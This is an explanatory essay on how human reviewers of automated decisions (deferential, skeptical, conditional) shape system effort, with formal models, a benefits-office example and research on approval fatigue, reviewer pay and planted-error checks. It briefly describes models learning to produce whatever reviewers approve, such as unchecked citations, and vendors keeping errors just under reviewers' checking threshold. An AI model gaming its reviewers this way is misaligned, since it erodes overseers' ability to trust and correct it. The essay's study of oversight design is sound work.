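# Human Review of Automated Decisions: Deferential, Skeptical and Conditional Reviewers

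## The basic setting of system, reviewer and effort

In human review of automated decisions, a machine proposes a decision and a person can uphold or overturn it. Welfare offices use it for benefit claims, and programmers use it when they approve code that an AI agent has written. Much of the debate is about how often the reviewer catches the machine's mistakes. In an older line of work, political scientists and legal scholars who study courts reviewing government agencies examine how the reviewer's way of ruling changes the proposals that arrive. A reviewer can accept everything, reject everything, or accept only proposals that the proposer has visibly worked to justify. Each approach gives whoever builds and runs the machine different reasons to take care.

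### A benefits office

A state agency that pays unemployment benefit might use software to read each claim file and propose granting or refusing the claim. An official then reviews the proposal and a log of what the software consulted. If the official upholds the proposal, the letter goes out that day. If the official overturns it, the claim joins a queue and a caseworker decides it by hand some weeks later. The official is the reviewer. The system is the party whose decisions are reviewed, which includes the software and whoever builds, trains or runs it.

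Nevada has built a similar system for appeals over unemployment benefits. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), a Google tool compares the hearing transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision to a human referee, who verifies the findings. No ruling takes effect until the referee signs off. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, while a person needs ten minutes to several hours, but the referee's check can add another ten to thirty minutes. The tool saves more time the less the referee checks, and on a simple case with a full check it may save none, as one state senator suspected.

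A reviewer, in the sense used here, must have real power to overturn the system's decision. In November 2025 Australia made an assessment tool mandatory for aged-care funding. Human assessors collect the data and the tool sets the funding level. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that assessors could not override the tool, even when people whose health had worsened received less funding than before, so these assessors are not reviewers. The setting also excludes the trial described in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, in which Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to pick benefit claims for a second look. Staff decide those cases, but the model does not propose a decision for them to uphold.

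### The order of moves

Events in the benefits office run in a fixed order:

1. The system chooses how much effort to make.
2. It proposes a decision on the claim.
3. The official sees the proposal and some of the effort behind it, and upholds or overturns.
4. An upheld proposal takes effect. Otherwise a default applies, here the queue for a decision by hand.

Effort means work that takes time or money and makes the decisions better or better justified. For a machine, most of this work happens before any claim arrives. Nevada's employment department tested its tool on old appeals and found that it sometimes cited the wrong law and missed some of the documents. Its director told The Nevada Independent that both faults were fixed, but that accuracy was taking "a lot longer than we thought". The DWP has a tool that matches the illness a claimant reports to a standard list before a member of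 staff decides the claim. According to The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits*, the first version compared spellings and found the right match 35 percent of the time. The current version finds it 87 percent of the time.

Some effort also goes into individual cases. The AI company Anthropic sells models with a setting for this effort. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as a trade-off between thoroughness and the number of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes and that customers pay for. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, adds that the setting controls how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it works before checking in with the user. An agency that turns the setting down saves money on every claim.

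The official sees only part of all this. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models courts and agencies under the same limit. The quality of a regulation rises, at a decreasing rate, with each of two kinds of agency effort, observable and unobservable, but the court sees only the first and has to infer the second. A court can tell whether an agency followed the required procedure, compiled a detailed record and answered objections, but it is much worse at telling whether the science was sound. In the benefits office, the log shows whether the software matched a claim against the employer's wage records. It does not show how many old cases the vendor tested, or whether anyone looked into the failures.

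In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, the status quo stays in force whether a court strikes down a rule or sends it back to the agency. The reviewer therefore compares each proposal with this default, however far both fall short of a perfect decision. An official who knows that the queue is ten weeks long has a reason to uphold proposals that would look too weak if the queue were two days.

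### Three rules for ruling

A reviewer's strategy is a rule that assigns a ruling to every level of effort *e* that the reviewer might observe.

- A deferential reviewer upholds the proposal for every value of *e*.
- A skeptical reviewer overturns it for every value of *e*.
- A conditional reviewer upholds it if *e* reaches some threshold *e*\*, and otherwise overturns it. In the benefits office, the threshold might be a match against wage records.

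In *Reviewing Procedure versus Judging Substance*, Turner (2022) includes these rules in a formal model and calls them perfect deference, perfect skepticism and conditional deference.

A reviewer's strategy can be hard to infer from behaviour because it covers files the reviewer may never see. An official who upholds a hundred well-prepared proposals in a row could be deferential or conditional, and only their response to a badly prepared one would show which. The DWP says that it has trained staff to check its tool's matches and not simply accept them. Staff who accepted every match would soon have been noticed with the early version of the tool, which was wrong about two times in three, but could go unnoticed for some time with the current version.

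A survey of how far officials trust their software, or how sure they are of their rulings, would not reveal which of the three rules they follow. Someone can distrust a machine and still approve all its output because the work keeps coming. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, found that participants ran tests and looked over results but failed to obtain the evidence that would have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied a good deal.

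### Slack and drift

One of the two things that can go wrong on the system's side is slack, which is too little effort. The agency in the example shows slack if it skips the match against wage records to save money, even though the match would prevent enough wrong decisions to be worth its cost. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that US states facing penalties for errors in food-benefit payments are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to scan applications. This may be a real case of slack, depending on what proper testing would have cost the states and how long the penalties gave them to do it.

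Drift means that the decisions aim at something other than what the reviewer or the public wants. Suppose that overpayments come out of the agency's budget and wrongful refusals do not, and that the agency tunes its software to refuse doubtful claims. It may have tested that software superbly. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson trace drift in human agencies to several sources, among them capture by the industries they regulate, officials' career ambitions and plain cognitive bias. (Some authors use "drift" for both problems.)

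Their model deals with a fairly mild disagreement between agency and court. Both prefer a better-made rule, other things equal, but they disagree about how good a rule must be to improve on the status quo. They warn that their analysis may fit less well where an agency mainly pursues goals the court finds objectionable.

### Best response and equilibrium

A party's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the other party does. Suppose matching a claim against wage records costs the agency $4, each overturned proposal costs it $20 in caseworkers' time, and the agency cares only about these costs. If the official upholds matched claims and overturns the rest, the agency's best response is to match, because spending $4 avoids losing $20.

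Two strategies form an equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Suppose the official wants as few wrong decisions as possible, and that 5 percent of matched proposals, 25 percent of unmatched proposals and 10 percent of decisions by hand are wrong. The official then does best to uphold matched proposals and send unmatched ones to the queue, because deciding by hand produces more errors than the former and fewer than the latter. Conditional review and matching therefore form an equilibrium.

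The same figures also allow a worse equilibrium. If the official overturns everything, the agency keeps its $4 and matches nothing, and if the agency matches nothing, the official is right to overturn everything. Game theorists usually discard this equilibrium because an official who did find a matched claim would want to uphold it. But that argument only works if the log shows the official which claims were matched. If the official cannot tell, the ruling cannot depend on whether the agency spent the $4, so the agency never spends it and the worse equilibrium is the only one left.

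Even with the log, the official cannot enforce every standard they might want. Suppose a telephone call to the employer costs another $6 and brings errors down to 2 percent. If the agency believed the official would reject every claim without a call, it would pay for the calls, since $10 is still less than $20. But once a claim arrives with a match and no call, the official does better to uphold it (5 percent wrong) than to send it to the queue (10 percent), and the agency can work that out in advance. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson find the same difficulty in courts. The overseer would like to threaten rejection even at some levels of visible effort that it would actually accept, but the threat is not credible because the agency moves first.

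### Who responds to the reviewer

In the example the agency does the calculating, but often a vendor does too. Nevada's contract with Google required that state workers judge the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten, so the vendor has a direct reason to learn what those workers accept. The department has also abandoned a plan to use AI for invoicing because it did not deliver the promised benefits, which suggests that a vendor cannot be sure of keeping the work. Both agencies and vendors can study the official and adjust their spending before the first ruling.

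A model can also respond to reviewers, through training. In a simple version, the model generates many proposals, each approval counts as a reward, and the developer's training procedure makes proposals resembling the rewarded ones more likely. After enough rounds, the model produces more of whatever reviewers approve. The model doesn't need to intend this or represent the reviewer in any way. If officials tend to approve proposals with long lists of citations, training favours long lists, whether or not the citations have been checked.

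A model can't learn from a reviewer who gives every proposal the same ruling, because a reward that never varies favours no output over any other. If the developer also penalises long and expensive work during training, the model will tend to check its proposals less.

Rulings may already feed back in this way in Nevada. The state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation promised a "virtuous cycle" in its award application, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), with referees' decisions and feedback refining the AI. The document is promotional and reports large gains from a tool that The Nevada Independent later found had not yet been rolled out, so it is better evidence of the department's plans than of its practice. Researchers have begun to study the loop directly. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) treats training as a game between a solver model, which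 does the task, and an auditor model, which may inspect the result.

For a model, "best response" must be read more loosely, as a point where further training would change nothing. Training may never reach that point. A model that its developer has stopped training does not respond to the official's decisions, so any response has to come from the people who run it.

### Why models of courts fit, and where they stop fitting

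Courts faced a version of this problem long before benefit offices had software. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points to two features that AI systems share with government agencies: they know more about the matter in hand than whoever oversees them, and their aims may diverge from the overseer's. A third feature concerns the overseer's power. A US court can strike down a regulation but generally cannot write a new one, and much the same holds for the White House office that reviews major rules before agencies issue them. Turner calls such review reactive: the agency sets the agenda, and the overseer approves or vetoes. The official in the benefits office is in a similar position. The software has gone through the whole file and the official has not, the agency may care most about its budget, and the official can send a claim to the queue but cannot write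 a different decision. (Nevada's referees can, since they keep full authority over the outcome.)

The analogy is weakest on correction. In models of judicial review, the agency's aims are generally fixed, and the question is what the court can get from the agency given those aims. Caputo observes that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to correct than people once someone has found the fault. The agency that owns the benefits software can have it retrained within months, whereas a court cannot retrain a department's civil servants to want something else. An official's reasons for overturning a proposal may be the best available guide to what needs changing in the software.

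## A formal model of the three kinds of reviewer

In the wage-records example, the official and the agency disagreed only about money. The agency wanted to save $4 on a check, and the official wanted fewer wrong decisions. Reviewers and systems often also apply different standards for what a right decision is. Ian Turner, a political scientist at Yale, built a model that includes both kinds of disagreement. Nobody in the model starts out trusting or suspicious. Each reviewer chooses the ruling that would bring the outcome closest to what they want. These choices produce the three rules, under which a reviewer upholds every decision, no decisions, or only those made carefully.

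### The parts of the model

Suppose the benefits software proposes a monthly hardship supplement for each claimant, in units of $100. The official can uphold the award or overturn it, and a claimant whose award the official overturns gets nothing extra. The model then has these parts:

- The state, ω, is what the case calls for. It is 0, 1 or some larger number θ, with probabilities p0, p1 and pθ. Some claimants need no supplement, some need $100, and a few need a good deal more. The system learns the state. The reviewer knows only the probabilities.
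- Effort, *e*, is either low (0) or high (1). High effort costs the system κ.
- The policy, *x*, is the amount the system aims to pay.
- The implementation error is the gap between the aim and what actually happens, for instance because the software misread the size of a household. It averages zero. Its variance is V(0) after low effort and falls to V(1) after high effort.
- A reversal costs the system π, which might stand for rework, embarrassment or a penalty in a contract. It also sets the policy to 0 and the error variance to V(0), even if the system had worked hard.
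- The preference gap, β, measures how far the two parties disagree. The system wants the outcome to equal ω, and the reviewer wants it to equal ω − β. An official with a gap of 1.3 thinks the agency's idea of a fair supplement is $130 too generous.

Both parties' losses grow with the square of the miss, so a $200 miss is four times as bad as a $100 miss. Squaring also simplifies the algebra, because when the error averages zero, the expected loss is the squared distance between the aim and the target plus the variance of the error.

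The system chooses its effort, learns the state and sets the policy. The reviewer then sees the effort, but neither the state nor the policy, and rules. Turner, in *Reviewing Procedure vs. Judging Substance*, calls this procedural review. In the office, it would mean that the official reads the log of what the software checked and never looks at the amount. (In the paper's other model the reviewer sees the policy too, and the system may then disguise what it knows.)

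### What the system proposes

The system always sets the policy equal to the state. It has already made its effort when it picks an amount, and the official does not see the amount, so the ruling cannot depend on it. If the official upholds the decision, an amount $100 too high or too low raises the system's squared loss by exactly 1. If the official overturns it, the amount makes no difference, so the correct amount is as good as any other.

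A ruling in procedural review can therefore affect slack but not drift. If an official thinks awards are $130 too generous, the awards they uphold will still be $130 too generous on average in their view, regardless of the system's effort.

### Where the thresholds come from

If the reviewer upholds, the system has aimed at ω while the reviewer wanted ω − β. The miss is β in every state, and the expected loss is

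β² + V(*e*).

If the reviewer overturns, the policy is 0 and the size of the miss depends on the state. The expected loss is

p0β² + p1(1 − β)² + pθ(θ − β)² + V(0).

Multiplying out the squares leaves a β² on each side, because the probabilities add up to one, and the two cancel. The reviewer does better to uphold when

2β(p1 + pθθ) ≤ p1 + pθθ² + V(0) − V(*e*).

The left side is what the reviewer gains by cutting an overgenerous policy to zero. The right side is the resulting loss, since people with real needs get nothing and the reviewer discards whatever precision the system's effort had achieved.

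Dividing by 2(p1 + pθθ) gives the largest preference gap at which the reviewer still upholds. After low effort the two variances cancel and the limit is

β0 = (p1 + pθθ²) / 2(p1 + pθθ).

After high effort it is

β1 = (p1 + pθθ² + V(0) − V(1)) / 2(p1 + pθθ).

Since V(0) is larger than V(1), β1 is larger than β0. A reviewer whose gap is below β0 upholds even low effort, and Turner calls this reviewer perfectly deferential. A reviewer whose gap is above β1 overturns even high effort and is perfectly skeptical. A reviewer whose gap is between the two thresholds upholds high effort and overturns low effort, which is conditional deference.

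The paper's online appendix reverses this order in places. Turner writes β1 < β0 just before the result on effort and again in the statement of that result, next to a remark about the variances that implies the opposite. The closing proposition also puts the deferential reviewer's gap above both thresholds. The proof in between has the correct order, β0 < β1.

### How the system responds

Facing a deferential reviewer, the system loses V(0) if it makes low effort and V(1) + κ if it makes high effort. It works hard only if

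V(0) − V(1) ≥ κ.

A system with no reviewer would follow the same rule, taking care when the extra precision is worth its own effort. The official's signature therefore does not affect how much care the system takes.

With a skeptical reviewer, the policy ends up at 0, the error variance is V(0), and the system's loss is π whatever it does. High effort would only add κ to that loss, so the system never chooses it.

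Under conditional review, high effort again costs the system V(1) + κ. Low effort now brings a reversal, which costs p1 + pθθ² + V(0) + π. The system works hard if

p1 + pθθ² + V(0) − V(1) + π ≥ κ.

(The last line of the appendix's proof omits the factor θ², though the statement of the result includes it.) The left side now includes two quantities that were absent under deference. The first is π, the direct cost of a reversal. The second, p1 + pθθ², is the system's loss when claimants who need a supplement get none, and it appears only because Turner's agency cares about outcomes. For a vendor that cared only about its own costs, the condition would reduce to π ≥ κ, as in the wage-records example, where the agency spent $4 to avoid losing $20.

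The added terms are never negative, so conditional review cannot reduce the system's effort below what it would be without review. Skeptical review can reduce it when the gain in precision from high effort outweighs the burden, because the system would then exert high effort without review but not under a reviewer who overturns everything. The result for conditional review may be specific to this model. In *Working smart and hard?*, which presents an earlier model of agencies and courts, Turner (2017) found that when a court's deference depends on effort, review can either strengthen or weaken the incentive to exert it.

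### A worked example

Suppose half of all claimants need no supplement, 30 percent need $100 and 20 percent need $300, so that p0 = 0.5, p1 = 0.3, pθ = 0.2 and θ = 3. High effort cuts the error variance from 0.9 to 0.3 and costs κ = 1. Then

p1 + pθθ = 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9,

p1 + pθθ² = 0.3 + 1.8 = 2.1,

β0 = 2.1 / 1.8, or about 1.17, and

β1 = (2.1 + 0.6) / 1.8 = 1.5.

Officials uphold everything if they think the agency is less than about $117 too generous, and overturn everything if they think it is more than $150 too generous. The system's losses against each kind of reviewer are as follows.

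| Reviewer | Preference gap | Loss after low effort | Loss after high effort | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential | below 1.17 | 0.9 | 1.3 | low effort |
| Conditional | 1.17 to 1.5 | 3.0 + π | 1.3 | high effort |
| Skeptical | above 1.5 | 3.0 + π | 4.0 + π | low effort |

Only the conditional reviewer gets high effort, even if reversals carry no direct penalty for the system (π = 0). This result holds for a wide range of effort costs, from just above κ = 0.6 up to κ = 2.7 + π. At or below 0.6, the deferential reviewer would get high effort too, and above 2.7 + π no reviewer would.

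For a reviewing official with a gap of 1.3, the loss from upholding is 1.69 + 0.3 = 1.99 when effort is high and 1.69 + 0.9 = 2.59 when effort is low. The loss from overturning is 0.845 + 0.027 + 0.578 + 0.9 = 2.35, so the official upholds high-effort work and overturns low-effort work.

Disagreeing more with the system can leave the official better off. An official with a gap of 1.0 is deferential, gets low effort and loses 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9. An official with a gap of 1.2 is conditional, gets high effort and loses 1.44 + 0.3 = 1.74. The official with the smaller gap would also like to demand high effort, but is too close to the agency's aims to make a credible threat to overturn. The agency knows that this official would lose 1.9 by upholding a low-effort award and 2.2 by overturning it. *Political Agency, Oversight, and Bias* (Turner, 2019) reaches a related conclusion about a third party,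 such as the public, whose welfare depends on the combined actions of an agent and an overseer. Where oversight improves the agent's incentive to invest in quality, the third party always benefits from an agent whose bias runs opposite to the overseer's.

### Why the same official can be all three

Under the formulas for β0 and β1, a reviewer's type depends on the preference gap, the mix of cases and how much effort improves the result, not on the reviewer's character. The same person can therefore change type when the caseload changes.

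With everything else fixed, the decisions of the official with a gap of 1.3 depend on how much the neediest claimants need. If they need $200 a month instead of $300, the thresholds fall to about 0.79 and 1.21, and the official overturns everything. If they need $400, the thresholds rise to about 1.59 and 1.86, and the official upholds everything. The official's opinion of the software is the same in each case, but the harm from a reversal changes because overturning leaves the neediest fifth with nothing, and the resulting loss grows with the square of their need.

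The lower threshold also equals half the average state plus the variance of the state divided by twice the average. In the example, the first term is 0.45 and the second is about 0.72, so most of this office's room for deference comes from differences between cases that the system can detect and the official cannot. If every claimant needed the same $90, an official with a gap of more than 0.45 would refuse to uphold low-effort work. This makes precise the familiar argument that reviewers should defer to expertise, which depends on cases differing a lot and the default treating them all alike.

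One objection to the model is that nobody observes β. If an official rejects everything, one can always say that the gap must have been large, so the model can explain any behaviour. We can test the explanation by seeing how the official responds when the stakes rise or the testing improves. Someone who rejects by temperament should keep rejecting, while Turner's reviewer should switch at some point. Real officials are probably a mix of both. The distinction still matters to an agency deciding what to do about an official who rejects everything, because training the official to be more open-minded would do nothing if the cause is a real disagreement about how generous awards should be.

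### How much effort matters

The range of preference gaps that produces a conditional reviewer has the width

β1 − β0 = (V(0) − V(1)) / 2(p1 + pθθ).

In the example, the width is 0.6 / 1.8, or about 0.33. If effort made no difference to the error, the width would be zero, and every reviewer would be either deferential or skeptical. The more effort improves the result, the wider the range of officials whom good work can persuade. Only the upper limit of the range rises, because the improvement appears in β1 and not in β0. A larger improvement therefore turns some skeptics into conditional reviewers but does not affect deferential ones.

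A wide band doesn't always mean that conditional review achieves much. Suppose sloppy work were worse, with V(0) at 1.5 instead of 0.9. The band would double to about 0.67. But high effort would now remove 1.2 of variance at a cost of 1, so the system would make that effort even under a deferential reviewer. The conditional reviewer changes the system's behaviour when the improvement is big enough to sway the reviewer but smaller than its cost to the system. A plausible example is testing that mainly spares claimants trouble and saves the agency little.

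### What a record of rulings can show

In the worked example, officials with gaps of 1.0 and 1.3 both uphold every award, though the error variance is 0.9 in the first office and 0.3 in the second. An auditor who saw only the rulings could not tell these offices apart, because the system has adjusted to each of the officials before they make any rulings.

Researchers face the same difficulty with real courts. Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, assembled about 500,000 published decisions of the US Supreme Court and Courts of Appeals since 1875 and used language models trained on experts' annotations to classify how agencies fared. The period includes the four decades of *Chevron* deference, when courts had to accept an agency's permissible reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024. Agencies did not consistently win more often when the law required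 courts to defer more.

One possible reason is that agencies facing deferential courts adopted bolder readings of their statutes, so their win rate stayed level even though their behaviour changed. Stiglitz treats this as a serious obstacle and uses best-case and worst-case assumptions to bound such distortions. The article nonetheless leans towards a simpler explanation, that the legal doctrine has little effect on who wins. The data cannot test Turner's procedural model directly, because these courts were judging how agencies read the law, not how carefully they had worked. Still, the data give a good reason to distrust approval rates as a measure of how strict a reviewer is.

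### Loosening the assumptions

Turner's reviewer sees the system's effort perfectly. If the official with a gap of 1.3 could see none of it, the system would make no effort and the official would overturn everything, as in the wage-records example without a log. The official would then lose 2.35 instead of 1.99, and the system would lose 3.0 + π instead of 1.3. Both would give up something for a log that the official could trust. Most real logs show only part of the work, and Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson found that agencies then put too much effort into the visible part and too little into the rest.

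Restricting the system to two levels of effort makes conditional review look better than it is. Suppose the system can choose any level between 0 and 1, and each tenth of full effort subtracts 0.1 from its payoff and removes 0.06 of variance. The official with a gap of 1.3 will uphold once the variance has fallen by 0.24, which takes four tenths of full effort. The system stops there, because each further tenth would subtract more from its payoff than it adds. The official then loses 1.69 + 0.66 = 2.35, the same as from overturning everything. Conditional review has produced some effort, and claimants may well be better off for it, but the official no longer benefits. The official did well in the two-level version only because the system couldn't choose partial effort, as software with an adjustable effort setting can, including the Anthropic models described earlier.

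When effort is graded, conditional reviewers also differ in how much of it they require. At a gap of 1.2, the official requires a tenth of full effort before approving, and at 1.4, seven tenths. The more reviewers disagree with the system, the more effort they require, until no amount is enough.

In Turner's case, the reviewer is also known in advance. A large benefits office has many officials, and the agency has to choose one standard of testing before it knows who will get which file. With the original two levels of effort and no direct penalty to the system for reversals, high effort is worthwhile if at least 19 percent of files go to conditional officials and the rest go to deferential ones. If the rest go to skeptical officials, the threshold is 37 percent. A direct penalty for reversals would lower both thresholds. So an office can sustain high effort without every official being conditional.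 Deferential officials benefit from the standard their conditional colleagues enforce, while skeptical officials make that standard harder to sustain because effort on their files is wasted.

Finally, the model assumes that review places no burden on the official. In practice, an official who overturns an award may have to write reasons, answer a complaint or explain the backlog to a manager. Suppose this burden is 0.3 in the units of the example. It adds 0.3 to the numerator of each threshold, which moves β0 to about 1.33 and β1 to about 1.67. The official with a gap of 1.3, who used to get high effort, now upholds everything and gets low effort. An official with a gap of 1.6 goes from overturning everything to upholding good work. The width of the band stays the same, so the effect on the system depends on the officials' gaps.

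Stiglitz argues that US courts feel a similar pressure. They lack the capacity to decide most cases afresh, so they have reason to defer in ordinary ones whatever standard the law sets. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) derives the same tendency for people who receive advice from AI. A person can rationally accept the machine's answer, even though they would be more accurate alone, because working the problem out takes effort.

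If reading the log took effort, a different problem would arise. Deferential and skeptical officials can rule without opening it, so only the conditional official would have to make that effort. If that official is confident that the system has worked hard, reading the log is a waste of time. But once the official stops reading, the system has no incentive to keep working hard.

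## Reviewers who defer and why they stop checking

In Turner's model, an official upholds every decision because overturning one would, on average, make the outcome worse. Real officials may do so for other reasons, and their approvals look the same whatever the reason.

In justified deference, the official upholds the software's proposals because the software is more accurate on these claims than the official would be. In rational neglect, checking would catch some errors, but the official would gain too little from it to justify the effort. In automation bias, the official accepts a proposal because a machine produced it, but would have questioned the same proposal from a colleague.

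An agency that wants more checking needs to know why its reviewers defer. Better pay or more time can fix neglect, but would do little for an official who trusts machines by reflex and would be wasted on one who has nothing to add. The reason also affects how far the system's standards can slip. An official who skips checks because errors are rare should start checking again when errors become common, while one with a settled bias may never notice.

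### When a reviewer ought to defer

Philosophers have long argued about how laypeople should treat experts' opinions, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) extends the argument to machines. Preemptionists hold that when you know a source is more reliable than you, its verdict should replace your own reasons, not just add to them. They argue that if the source has been right more often than you have, any compromise between its view and yours risks moving you away from the truth.

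An example shows how strong this argument is. Suppose the benefits software is wrong on 5 percent of claims and the official, working alone, on 20 percent. Reversing a grant or a refusal either corrects a wrong decision or makes a right one wrong, so reversals improve accuracy only if the software was wrong on more than half of the reversed claims. The official therefore has to find claims on which the software is over ten times as likely to be wrong as usual. If the software's error rate were 0.1 percent, it would have to be over 500 times as likely to be wrong on those claims.

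Lange nonetheless rejects preemptionism, because three old objections to it are stronger when the expert is a machine. The expert may not have considered something the layperson knows, and a machine's impressive record encourages people to assume that it has. People can also keep deferring to a bad authority, and a machine shows none of the hesitation or incoherence that might reveal a bad human expert. Finally, a doctor who replaces their own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasons.

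Lange proposes that people should defer to a proven system by default, but withhold or revisit that deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as a letter that reached the benefits office after the software had read the file.

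The main objection is again the track-record argument, that every exception gives a less reliable judge a chance to overrule a more reliable one. I think this rules out overturning decisions on these grounds, but not taking a second look. Software that is wrong on 10 percent of seasonal workers' claims is still right on 90 percent of them, so the pattern alone justifies opening those files but not overturning the decisions. If two equally reliable and independent sources disagree about a yes-or-no question, each has an even chance of being wrong, so a closer look is clearly worthwhile.

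Human review can still do harm if reviewers overrate what they find. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that study automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction.

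Lange concedes that few current systems meet the conditions for this kind of deference. Somebody also has to watch for the four exceptions, which takes time because an official can't know that a late letter changes the case without reading it.

### The price of a careful reviewer

Suppose an employer cannot see whether a reviewer checks, and so pays a bonus *b* for each decision that turns out to be correct. A check costs the reviewer *c* and catches any error. The system errs with probability *q*. A reviewer who signs without looking earns *b*(1 − *q*) on average, and one who checks earns *b* − *c*. Checking pays only if

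*b* ≥ *c*/*q*.

As the system improves, *q* shrinks and the required bonus grows. The table shows how the bonus grows for a check that costs the reviewer $1.

| System's error rate | Smallest bonus per correct decision | Bonuses paid per error caught | Reviewer's cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $100 | $10 |
| 1% | $100 | $10,000 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

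Suppose a wrong decision does $50,000 of harm. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, preventing one takes $1,000 worth of checking, far less than the harm. But the employer would have to pay $1 million in bonuses for that checking, because the bonus also goes to the 999 decisions that were right anyway. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of their research, a rational firm may respond by delaying the adoption of better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Similarly, in an earlier model by Athey, Bryan and Gans, described in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, an organisation that wants its human agent to make an effort is more likely to cut investment in the AI's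 reliability. The reviewer's incentives thus affect which system gets built.

Knowledge at Wharton also recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Under the formula, this predictability lowers the cost of bonuses. Suppose a system errs on 1 percent of claims. If the errors could be in any claim, the employer must offer a $100 bonus on every claim, or about $10,000 per hundred claims. If all the errors fall in a known tenth of the claims, the error rate there is 10 percent, and a $10 bonus on each of those ten claims costs about $100 in total.

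A fixed bonus also lets a vendor work out how many errors its system can make before reviewers start checking. If a reviewer earns $20 for each error caught and each check costs $1, the reviewer has no financial reason to check until the error rate passes 5 percent. A vendor who knows this can cut back on testing until the error rate is just below that level. This assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. If the reviewer learns of a decline in accuracy only months later, the vendor can let errors rise above 5 percent in the meantime.

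The employer could instead fine reviewers for errors they miss. At a 0.1 percent error rate, a flat fee of a little over $1 per claim and a $1,000 fine for each missed error would motivate reviewers to check, and a reviewer who always checked would never pay the fine. But few people would accept a job with such fines, particularly if real checks sometimes fail. The paradox therefore depends on a limit to how much an employer can take from a reviewer. With such a limit, requiring a human reviewer without paying for vigilance may produce only the appearance of control, a criticism Ben Green has made of laws on human oversight.

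### Paying people to catch planted errors

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, asked whether a cleverer payment rule could escape the problem. In their model, a reviewer chooses how hard to check, *s*, from 0 to 1, and catches an error with probability φ(*s*). The final output is correct with probability

1 − *q*(1 − φ(*s*)).

Payments cannot be negative but can depend in any way on which outputs were correct. The employer may verify a random sample, reward agreement with other reviewers or pay a prize for a high overall score.

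When a system rarely makes mistakes, a careless reviewer has almost the same record as a careful one, which makes it expensive to reward careful checking. If reviewers are indifferent to risk and their pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, the expected payment needed to sustain a given amount of checking grows at least in proportion to 1/*q*, where *q* is the system's error rate. For more general payment rules and the same reviewers, Yin and colleagues prove the weaker result that the payment grows at least in proportion to log(1/*q*). When the error rate falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the first minimum rises a hundredfold and the second threefold. The best general rule could cost much more than the second minimum, but under either kind of rule the required payment grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

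Their solution is to plant errors. With probability ρ, the employer makes the AI give a wrong answer to a question whose right answer the employer knows. The reviewer knows how often this happens but not which cases are affected, and earns a bonus for correcting a planted error. Yin and colleagues call these cases sentinel tasks. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, the best amount of checking satisfies

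ρ*b*φ′(*s*) = *c*′(*s*).

The left side is the extra bonus the reviewer can expect from checking slightly harder, and the right side is the extra cost. The system's error rate *q* appears on neither side. In the simplest example, where φ(*s*) = *s* and checking costs *s*²/2, the reviewer chooses *s* = ρ*b*.

In the $1 example, suppose the employer plants errors in 5 percent of claims and pays $20 for each one corrected. Checking then earns the reviewer an average of 0.05 × $20 = $1 per claim, just enough to cover its cost. This keeps the reviewer alert, as an unreliable system would, without subjecting claimants to such a system. The employer spends about $1 per claim, plus the cost of preparing the errors, whether the system is wrong once in a hundred claims or once in a million. An ordinary spot check doesn't keep the reviewer alert, because the system was almost certainly right on a randomly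 chosen claim, so a careless reviewer passes.

The employer can make planted errors by altering the AI's output or reuse real mistakes that people corrected in the past. Real mistakes are harder to recognise as plants, but a very good system makes few of them. If reviewers learn what plants look like, they can earn the bonus without checking anything else. In a benefits office, someone would also have to stop any planted error the reviewer missed before the letter went out.

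Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data, where it cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 80 and 70 percent, respectively. The reviewers were simulated and behaved as the model assumes, so the tests didn't measure how real people would respond.

### Doing the work, checking it or just signing

In these payment models, the machine always does the work first. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), the worker also chooses whether to use the machine. A caseworker can decide a claim by hand, let the software decide and check the result, or let the software decide and sign without checking.

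Let *d* be the share of claims the caseworker hands to the software, and let pW and pA be the chances that the caseworker and the software get a claim right. With *s* and φ(*s*) as before, the chance of a correct decision is

(1 − *d*)pW + *d*pA + *d*(1 − pA)φ(*s*)pW.

The terms cover claims the caseworker gets right by hand, claims the software gets right, and claims the software gets wrong but the caseworker notices and corrects. The formula leaves out cases where a check turns a right answer into a wrong one.

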